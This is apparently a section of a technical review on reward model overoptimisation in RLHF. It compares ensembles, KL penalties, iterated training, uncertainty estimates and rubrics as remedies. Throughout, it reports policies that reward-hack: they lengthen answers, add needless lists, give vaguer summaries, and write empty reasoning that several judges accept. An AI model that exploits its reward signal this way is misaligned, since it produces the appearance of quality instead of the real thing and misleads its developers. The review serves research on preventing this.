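- **Length and copying.** Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence of text they shared with the original post also doubled.
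- **Vagueness.** When the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its article, the summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers. A summary that makes fewer specific statements has fewer chances to contradict the article.

The human comparisons contained a slight preference about length, which training exaggerated. Lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Yet training against each of three of the five members separately also produced lists about half the time. As with C in the example, the members agreed about these answers, so combining their scores could not remove the error.

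### Why the two studies differ

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, both under best-of-n and under PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different conclusions, and neither study tested them separately.

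Random label flips don't favour any particular kind of answer, so the errors they cause are likely to vary with the seed, and an ensemble is good at cancelling such errors. But human preferences contain consistent tendencies, such as a liking for longer summaries, that every member can learn and exaggerate.

Coste and colleagues' comparisons also matched the policy better, because the policy itself had written the answers before reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons came from a 52-billion-parameter model, but their policy was much smaller, so their reward models had to extrapolate from the start. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained the policy for longer, with 20,000 steps per run.

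The studies also tested for damage in different ways. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold model, which would miss any fault it shared with the five smaller models. Their sample answers suggest it did miss some. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained against a single model repeated that the airport was "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. Policies trained with the cautious rules wrote more varied text, but one placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away and the other 70. The airport is about 14 miles from the city centre. In another sample, the variance-penalised policy used the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph about cloud computing. Counting lists or measuring length, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, can reveal a habit even when every reward model scores it highly.

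### How much error does averaging remove?

Suppose that each of $k$ reward models makes errors with variance $s^2$, and that any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The variance of the mean contains $k$ terms of $s^2$ and $k(k-1)$ terms of $\rho s^2$, all divided by $k^2$, which simplifies to

$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The first part is the error the models share, and adding members does not reduce it. The second part shrinks as the ensemble grows. The table gives the fraction of a single model's error variance that remains.

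| Correlation $\rho$ | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, an ensemble of five removes about a third of the error variance, and adding 15 more models removes only another six percentage points. Keeping five models but lowering the correlation to 0.3 removes far more. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles do better when their members have different pretraining, and Coste and colleagues' finding that a fifth model added little.

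*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for accuracy. In its simplest example, if each model judges 84% of cases correctly and the errors are independent, five models together reach 99%. At a correlation of 0.5, five models reach 90%, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

The more optimistic theory depends on the reward models not sharing errors. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that as the number of averaged reward models $n$ grows, the trained policy's reward approaches the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$. Halving the remaining gap would then take four times as many models. A result of this kind cannot hold if all the models make the same mistake about an answer, because averaging more models does not remove the mistake.

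### What search can still exploit

The variance formula describes errors on ordinary answers, while training selects the answers with the most favourable errors. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect the two. Write $v$ for the error variance left after averaging, and suppose that the tails of the error distribution are no heavier than a normal distribution's. If a search picks the answer with the highest mean score from $K$ candidates, the score exceeds the answer's true quality, on average, by at most

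$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from any constant that affects all answers to the prompt equally.

In this bound, reducing the variance to a fraction $f$ of a single model's has the same effect as reducing the number of candidates from $K$ to $K^f$. For best-of-1,000 with five independent models, $f$ is 0.2, and the bound is the same as for best-of-4 with one model. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, $f$ is 0.68, and the bound matches best-of-110. Adding more such models, without limit, would lower it only to best-of-63. The bound keeps growing with $K$ unless $v$ is zero, so an ensemble with shared errors delays the damage from stronger search but cannot rule it out. Reinforcement learning can also reach answers where the errors are larger than expected from $v$.

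Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated the errors of four real reward models from three model families were. In two sets of tests, averaging the four reduced the error variance about as much as averaging 1.5 independent models would. If further models were equally correlated, averaging even an unlimited number would reduce it less than averaging two independent models. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers had no direct measure of quality and used a separate reward model from the Llama family instead. They prove that random errors in such a reference look exactly like an error shared by all the tested models, which makes the ensemble seem less diverse than it is.

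Their tests also give little reason to expect that a more sophisticated rule for combining scores would help much. Five reward models scored 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems by a small model that solved only about 3% of the problems it tried. The best single reward model picked a correct solution for nine problems, the mean for 12, and the minimum and a penalty for disagreement for 13 each. No rule was reliably better than the mean. About 44 of the problems had at least one correct attempt, so every rule missed most of them. The contrast with Coste and colleagues' PPO results makes sense if cautious rules help mainly when training finds answers that one or two reward models greatly overrate.

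The same paper proves that an ensemble's scores cannot reveal the error its members share. If five models all give an answer about 3 points, its true quality may be 3, with no shared error, or −2, with a shared error of 5. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation from them alone can tell the two apart. Disagreement between members measures only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces.

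### Cheaper ensembles

Running separate reward models takes a lot of compute, because every member of the ensemble has to score every answer the policy writes. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared three designs, each with three members built on a seven-billion-parameter model. The first uses three separate models, which need about 21 billion parameters in total. In the second, the members share one network and differ only in their last layer, so the total is barely above seven billion. The third also gives each member a low-rank adapter, a small set of trained weights that adjusts the shared network.

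Ensembles gave higher AlpacaEval win rates than a single reward model. Under best-of-n, separate models and adapters did best. Under PPO, adapters did best, but the researchers could not test three separate models because they did not fit into memory. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, adapters scored 4.35 and the shared backbone 4.20, but each score had an uncertainty of about 0.1, so the difference could be due to chance. Using the mean reward worked about as well as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from it. The PPO curves covered only about 300 steps, so they show that ensembles gave better answers early in training but provide little evidence about a later collapse.

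A shared backbone has a mathematical limitation when the rule is the mean. If $\phi$ is the backbone's representation of an answer and $w_i$ are the weights of member $i$'s last layer, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i^\top \phi = \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top}\phi.$$

When the reward models in an ensemble differ only in their last layer, their mean score equals the score of a single model whose last layer uses the average of their weights. Training the extra members may still make those average weights more stable, but during reinforcement learning they add information only if the rule for combining scores uses the spread between them.

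*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) did use the spread of the ensemble's scores in training. The researchers partly trained a two-billion-parameter reward model, froze it, and made ten ensemble members by training ten separate last layers on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The members' scores for a single answer varied considerably, with an average variance above 4. The score differences between preferred and rejected answers also varied, so the members differed by more than a constant. They then trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue film reviews by up to ten tokens. In one set of runs, they strengthened the KL penalty for answers on which the members disagreed.

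A larger reward model scored the results. The starting model averaged 0.19, policies trained with ordinary PPO averaged 0.34, and the cautious ones averaged 0.22, so the cautious method produced much less improvement. The variance between runs was 0.06 for ordinary PPO and 0.012 for the cautious method. The authors describe the cautious method as safer, but that depends on which failures matter. If the run averages were normally distributed, about 2% of cautious runs and 8% of ordinary ones would score below zero, but 39% of cautious runs and 27% of ordinary ones would score below the starting model.

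Averaging the reward models' weights into a single network also saves computation, because scoring then takes no more computation than with one model. WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with separately fine-tuned reward models. A network's output is not a simple sum of its weights, so the averaged network only approximates the members' average score. Averaging also discards the disagreement between members, so the minimum and the variance penalty are no longer available. Eisenstein and colleagues note that work on both weight averaging and adapters had used only members with the same pretraining, which were less effective in their own experiments than members with different pretraining.

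In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the diversity inside one network. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", one of which is always active while the others specialise, and train the result on comparisons. They then merge the experts into a network of the original size. The merged network scored as quickly as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary model and four for the ensemble.

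In PPO runs with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, the two best merged versions generally had higher gold scores than WARM and ensembles using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. With merging, the gold score still fell after its peak, but it ended well above the score with an ordinary reward model. The differences were smaller with GPT-4.1 nano as a separate judge. The best merged version beat the mean ensemble on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. The second best lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won.

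The reward models in this comparison were also weak. On one set of human comparisons, the ordinary model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and the best merged version reached only 57.6%. Merging improved a poor reward model with little overhead, but the experiment does not show how much it would improve a good one.

### Can an ensemble reveal what its data lack?

Training five reward models on the same comparisons with different seeds shows how much the scores depend on the seed, but not how much they depend on which comparisons the developers happened to collect. The latter is the main source of error when data are scarce.

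Suppose people are indifferent between lists and plain paragraphs, and the dataset contains 100 comparisons between the two. Lists will win at least 55 of them by chance about 18% of the time, and every ensemble member will then train on the same accidental majority. If a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features with a small penalty on large weights, its training has exactly one best solution. All five seeds reach it, so the members agree perfectly, however few comparisons they have. In the four-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, where one mistaken comparison made a harmful feature look good, every member would learn the same mistake.

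The members of an ensemble disagree about some unfamiliar answers because they extrapolate differently, and this disagreement can expose a gap in the data. But shared pretraining or a pattern in the comparisons can make them extrapolate in the same direction, and then the ensemble doesn't reveal the gap. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes the policy toward answers where this happens. They cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it far from the training data.

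Training each member on a different random sample of the comparisons would reveal some of the scores that depend on which comparisons happened to be collected. The usual method draws as many comparisons as the dataset contains but allows repeats, so any one comparison is missing from about 37% of the samples. Members that never saw a decisive comparison can disagree with those that did. But each member learns from fewer distinct comparisons, and Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset because less data made the individual models worse. Resampling also can't supply a kind of answer that is missing from the whole dataset.

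In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving collected labels for the comparisons on which an ensemble's members disagreed most, but found no significant improvement over choosing comparisons at random. On artificial data, where they could measure the uncertainty accurately, the ensemble's disagreement was only weakly related to its error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

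Using models from different developers does not guarantee enough diversity either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems without a reward model trained on comparisons. Instead, four language models from different families were asked whether each answer was correct, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". One judge was the policy itself, and the other three stayed fixed.

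Averaging the logarithms of the judges' probabilities is already a cautious rule. A solution earns less if three judges give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1% than if all four give it 50%. The policy therefore needed a high probability from every judge to earn a high reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward continued to rise. The policy had found patterns of empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted. With a single judge, such patterns included assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

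Providing a few correct answers worked better than adding three reward models. When the researchers returned to a single reward model and gave it the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly over the same long run. With 10%, accuracy remained stable. These results come from one small model on problems with known answers, but they fit Afrin and Shihab's proof, since the correct answers supplied evidence about quality that the reward models' own scores could not.

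## What else prevents collapse, and at what cost?

Averaging several reward models does not remove the errors they share, and a policy that trains for long enough can exploit them. Other remedies stop the policy before it exploits these errors, correct them, or replace the learned reward with one that is harder to exploit. Some require almost no extra resources, while others need new labels in every round of training or a task with answers that a program can check.

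### Early stopping and KL penalties

The remedy that needs the least compute is to stop training before the gold reward falls. A KL penalty has a similar effect because it keeps the policy near its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so it worked like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on the training settings.

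The stopping point doesn't have to be exact. Under the formula they fitted to reinforcement learning runs, a policy at $x$ times the peak's distance from the starting point keeps a share

$$x\,(1-\log x)$$

of the largest possible gain in gold reward. Distance here is the square root of the KL divergence. Stopping at half the best KL divergence therefore keeps 95% of the gain, and stopping at twice the best value keeps 92%. At four times the best value only 61% remains, while a quarter of it still keeps 85%, so it is safer to stop too early than too late. The formula describes a smooth average decline, however, and some runs collapse within a few hundred steps.

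A developer still has to estimate where the peak lies, and the proxy reward is a poor guide. In constrained PPO, the developer runs experiments to find the proxy reward at which overoptimisation begins, then holds the policy's proxy reward below that level. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this method and found that the proxy reward stayed near the threshold while the gold reward kept changing. Comparing checkpoints on a trusted test or with human judges costs more, but it measures the quality the developer cares about.

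Zheng and colleagues achieved lasting stability with a KL penalty, so the developer no longer has to pick the right checkpoint. Their result doesn't show that the final policy is better than the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run.

The same penalty can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. Miao and colleagues trained policies against a standard reward model with and without a KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared these policies' answers with those of a policy trained against InfoRM, the reward model that compresses each answer before scoring it. The table gives InfoRM's win percentage minus its loss percentage, so a smaller number is better for the standard reward model.

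| Language model | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 44.6 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 20.4 | 51.0 | 62.7 | −2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.7 | 47.4 | 63.8 | −8.1 |

On harmlessness, the penalty brought the standard policy almost level with InfoRM, and in two cases put it ahead. On helpfulness, it made the standard policy's results worse with both Llama models and only slightly better with the other two. Each run trained on both kinds of prompt, so a penalty strong enough for one kind may have been too strong for the other.

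### Keeping the policy where the reward model has data

Dai and colleagues keep the policy close to the reward model's training data instead of penalising distance from the reference model. Their method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), checks whether each token the policy generates could have followed the preceding text in the reward model's training answers.

To estimate this, the researchers keep the layer that predicts the next token when they turn a language model into a reward model, and train it on the same answers as the scores. Write $p_D(a \mid s)$ for the predicted probability of token $a$ after text $s$. BSPO changes the value $Q$ that PPO's critic learns to predict:

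$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } p_D(a \mid s) > 0,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first line defines value in the usual way, as the current reward plus the expected value of what follows, discounted by $\gamma$. The second line gives an unsupported token the lowest possible value, so training makes it less likely regardless of how the reward model scores the finished answer. Supported tokens keep their normal value once the policy has stopped using unsupported ones. A KL penalty, by contrast, also discourages good answers that the reference model rarely gives.

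A test of the reward model supports the idea. Dai and colleagues paired answers from their training runs with the starting model's answers to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. In ordinary runs, unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimisation set in.

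The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes, each trained on 30,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. With BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards rose together at all three sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, including ensembles of four reward models. BSPO also prevented overoptimisation at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had already got worse. It adds very little computation because one network supplies both the score and the token probabilities.

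BSPO protects only against answers that look unfamiliar token by token. If a reward model has learned from its comparisons to overvalue lists, every token of a needless list is supported, so BSPO does not block it. Dai and colleagues assume a well-trained reward model and acknowledge that BSPO does not address preferences the reward model has learned wrongly. That assumption fails when there are very few comparisons. BSPO also needs a cut-off for which tokens count as supported, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A cut-off that is too strict would block real improvements.

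### Fresh comparisons in every round

Limiting the policy doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Iterated RLHF corrects some of them by collecting new comparisons between the trained policy's answers, then retraining the reward model and the policy.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four such rounds with a gold model in place of human judges. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. Each round added 1,000 comparisons and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. The paper compares ways of using the data, reward models and policies from earlier rounds, and repeats most designs with eight random seeds.

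| What carries over | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only | Far less overoptimisation than after one round |
| | 1,000 sampled from all rounds | Slightly better than the latest round only |
| | All rounds pooled | Best, especially at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward models | Latest only | About as good as combining them |
| | Mean score or averaged weights | No clear gain over the latest only |
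| Starting policy | Supervised model | Most robust |
| | Part of the way to the latest policy | Improved each round, but could not rescue badly overoptimised runs |
| | Latest policy | Average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four |

After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores. When every round restarted from the supervised model, the fourth round's gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences with all three ways of using the comparisons.

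Both the source and the number of comparisons contributed. A reward model trained only on the latest round had 1,000 comparisons, the same as in round one, but it resisted optimisation much better because the answers being compared came from a policy that had already been trained. Pooling all four rounds gave the fourth reward model 4,000 comparisons. This worked better than sampling 1,000 from the same rounds, so the larger number helped too. These datasets are tiny, close to the 2,000 comparisons below which Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing. Pooling might help less in a project that already has 100,000 comparisons.

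Combining reward models from different rounds helped more when the models were larger. By the fourth round, taking the mean or lowest score from 160-million-parameter reward models worked almost as well as pooling the data.

Restarting the policy from the supervised model helps because an overoptimised policy has lost much of its variety, so it samples few of the better answers that a corrected reward model could reinforce. The restart discards the previous round's training, but the new comparisons retain what was learned from it.

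Iteration reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Gains shrank after three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold reward remained after four. In every round, the two reward distributions moved apart again at high KL divergences. Each round also requires new labels, a new reward model and another reinforcement learning run. *Chasing the Tail* describes this standard remedy as costly and slow.

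### Getting more from the same comparisons

When new labels are too expensive, a developer can pretrain the reward model before training it on human labels. Dou and colleagues pretrained their reward model, POLAR, on sets of three answers to a prompt, two from one language model and one from another. POLAR learns to give a higher score to the pairing of the two answers from the same model. With the same human labels, this pretraining raised the resulting policy's average score over 20 benchmarks from 60.8 to 63.2.

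A larger reward model also helped, though an accuracy test would not have shown it. POLAR models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 52.7 when trained with the smaller one and 56.3 with the larger one.

Pretraining POLAR takes a lot of compute. In smaller experiments, the pretraining loss was proportional to $C^{-0.0342}$, where $C$ is the amount of compute, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 8%. Few developers would repeat pretraining on trillions of tokens for one project, though they could fine-tune a published model. POLAR also relies on reference answers from a stronger model, so a developer training the strongest model available would need people to write them.

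Zhao, Bai and Zhao's GFRIEND relies instead on a chat model's existing knowledge. For each labelled comparison, the model judges the two answers several times, writing out its reasoning before each choice. GFRIEND pairs every judgement that matches the human label with every one that doesn't, so two right and three wrong judgements yield six training pairs. It then trains the model to prefer the right judgement in each pair, giving more weight to pairs whose judgements differ more in correctness and confidence.

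With 3,000 comparisons, GFRIEND raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on RewardBench from 65.0% to 80.4%. A conventional reward model trained on the same comparisons reached 61.2%. That baseline looks unusually weak, since it scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on two other preference tests. The contrast is more believable on a test of medical questions, where GFRIEND scored 83% and the conventional model scored 68%.

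The additional judgements help the model apply its existing knowledge but add no information about what people prefer. The model's knowledge may also be limited in the same fields where labels are scarce. Zhao and colleagues report only judging accuracy, and accurate reward models have repeatedly produced bad policies. A model that reasons before every verdict also slows reinforcement learning, because it has to judge every answer the policy writes.

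InfoRM takes the opposite approach and restricts what the reward model can learn from. Call the answers $X$, the compressed representation $S$ and people's choices $Y$. Training looks for a representation that maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the representation contains about people's choices. The second measures what else it retains about the answers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training discourages this. The penalty is meant to remove incidental features, such as length. In Miao and colleagues' helpfulness tests on four language models, the InfoRM policy beat one trained on the mean of an ensemble every time, with wins exceeding losses by 13 to 34 points.

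Compression cannot remove a misleading feature that predicts the choices in the training data. If longer answers won most comparisons, length is informative, so the representation will keep it.

The researchers also used their detector of unusual answers as a penalty during reinforcement learning. They subtract from the reward a multiple of each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the supervised model's answers, measured in the compressed representation. Unlike a KL penalty, this lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the representation stays similar. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding the new penalty turned an 8-point deficit on harmlessness against the standard model with a KL penalty into a 7-point lead. On helpfulness, it beat plain InfoRM by only 3 points. All of these results depend on GPT-4's judgement.

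### Training on known exploits

In adversarial training, the developer takes answers that fool the reward model, labels them as bad, and adds them to the model's training data. This worked well for the language-model judge that learned to reject empty openings. But the developer has to find the exploits first, and may have to retrain the reward model for each new kind.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, edit the reward model's last layer instead of retraining it. They first built a test of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a version containing one planted fault, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. All eight reward models they tested did poorly on some kinds of fault. When the fault was missing caveats in a legal answer, one model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time.

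A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum $w^\top h$ of the numbers $h$ that represent the answer in its last layer. For each kind of fault, HARVE takes the training pairs that fool the reward model and averages the change in $h$ from the sound answer to the faulty one. These average changes define the directions to remove. If $P$ projects onto them, the new weights are

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

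Suppose $w = (3, 2)$ and a fault moves an answer one unit along the first axis, which raises its score by 3. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $(0, 2)$ and the fault no longer affects the score. With $\alpha = 1.25$, the new weights are $(-0.75, 2)$ and the fault lowers the score by 0.75.

The edit used about 20 training pairs for each kind of fault. Judging by the results table, average accuracy rose from 62% to 86% on the three or four kinds that each reward model had handled worst, though the paper's text gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with ordinary comparisons, a simple form of adversarial training, reached only 70%. On the other kinds of fault, accuracy rose for five of the reward models and fell slightly for three.

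Liu, Bo and colleagues did not use the edited models for reinforcement learning, and the gains may not fully carry over, for two reasons. First, training pushes a policy towards any answer that scores highly, including answers with faults that nobody has listed. Second, the chosen values of $\alpha$ were all above 1, so the edited models penalise the removed features instead of ignoring them. A policy might then earn reward by overdoing the opposite, for instance by adding caveats to everything.

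### Estimating doubt with one reward model

A single reward model can also provide an estimate of doubt, at far lower cost than an ensemble. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), compute it from the last layer. If $e$ is the list of numbers that represents an answer there, its uncertainty is

$$U = b\,\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

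where the sum runs over every answer in the reward model's training data, $\lambda$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the level of confidence. Suppose that $M$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the training answers rarely varied along the second axis. An answer one unit along the first axis then has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, and an answer one unit along the second has $b$.

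The researchers tested this uncertainty estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The estimate rose as PPO continued and the proxy reward moved away from the gold reward. It tracked the gap between the two rewards about as well as an ensemble of three seven-billion-parameter models. An ensemble of three smaller models, with roughly the same total size as the single reward model, did much worse. On Reddit summaries, its disagreement was negatively correlated with the gap.

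The formula adds up the answers themselves. If both answers in every comparison begin with a greeting, it counts greetings as thoroughly tested, although no comparison shows whether people like them. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score avoids this weakness because it uses the differences between compared answers.

The training method built on this estimate, AdvPO, looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable last-layer weights $\varphi$ that are still plausible:

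$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_\varphi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term subtracts the score of a set of acceptable reference answers, so the policy only has to score higher than those. AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each answer separately. Suppose the value of formality could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and a policy writes formal and informal answers equally often. Separate penalties lower the scores of both kinds by 1, but under any single value of formality, the gains and losses cancel.

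Zhang, Ton and colleagues then trained policies on human preferences and compared them using GPT-4 and human labelling. The table lists AdvPO's wins and losses.

| Opponent | Dialogue: won, lost | Reddit summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 29.3%, 21.9% | 60%, 33% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |

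AdvPO won every comparison, but on summaries much of its advantage came from the reference answers. Full AdvPO beat the version without reference answers by almost as much as it beat PPO, which suggests that the pessimistic weights alone added little on summaries. When PPO also had the reference answers, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16.

The method measures uncertainty only in the last layer. If the earlier layers represent a bad answer like a good one, the bad answer will get a low uncertainty estimate and a high score. The experiments did not include models near 70 billion parameters.

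### Replacing the learned reward

Verifiable rewards can replace the reward model where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. Dou and colleagues point out that suitable rules for writing or translation are complicated and hard to design in advance. Policies can also learn to pass weak tests without solving the task.

Cheng and colleagues, and Rentschler and Roberts, found that checking a tenth of the problems can be enough to stabilise training. Developers who can check only part of their data can therefore add these checks to a learned reward with little extra work.

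Rubrics extend the idea to open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight $w_i$. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, recording $V_i$ as 1 or 0, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i V_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For a question about a patient with alarming symptoms, naming the correct diagnosis might have a weight of 3 and mentioning the usual treatment a weight of 1. An answer that names the diagnosis but omits the treatment scores 0.75. Style adds nothing to the score unless a criterion covers it, so the policy has fewer incidental features to exploit.

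The drawback of rubrics is that excellent and merely good answers often meet the same criteria and tie. *Chasing the Tail* addresses this by having GPT-4.1 read two strong answers to the same prompt, identify what separates them and add it to the rubric. In one medical example, only one of two tied answers called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so this became a new criterion.

The researchers trained the same policy on the same kind of medical questions as in their tests of learned reward models, so the results can be compared directly.

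| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best learned reward model | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

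A simple rubric scored no better on HealthBench than a learned reward model, and its win rate was lower. The best rubrics beat the learned model on both measures. The HealthBench scores are stronger evidence than the win rates, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates.

Better rubrics also delayed overoptimisation. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the best rubrics declined only late in training. The best rubrics still ranked only 48% of pairs of strong answers correctly, counting ties as errors, so the policy could still find many mistakes to exploit. By planting flaws, Wang and colleagues also showed that a policy can learn to exploit a judge that marks by written criteria.

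Rubrics reduce the need for human comparisons, but they require a strong model to write the criteria and example answers, and another to grade every answer during training. Someone must also be able to say what a good answer contains, which is easier for a medical question than for a poem.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | More labels? | More compute? | Checkable task? |
|---|---|---|---|
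| Early stopping or a KL penalty | Only to compare checkpoints | Very little | No |
| Restricting the policy to supported tokens | No | Very little | No |
| Iterated training | Yes, in every round | A new reward model and policy run per round | No |
| Reward model pretraining | No new comparisons, but reference answers | Very high, unless a published model is suitable | No |
| Few-shot generative reward model | A few thousand comparisons | Written reasoning for every judgement | No |
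| InfoRM and its distance penalty | No | Little | No |
| Adversarial training | Examples of each exploit | Further training of the reward model | No |
| Editing the last layer | About 20 examples of each exploit | Very little | No |
| Uncertainty from one reward model | No, but reference answers help | Little | No |
| Rubrics | No comparisons, but strong example answers | A language model marks every answer | Partly: someone must be able to write the criteria |
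| Verifiable rewards | No comparisons, but known answers or tests | Little for matching answers, more for running code | Yes |
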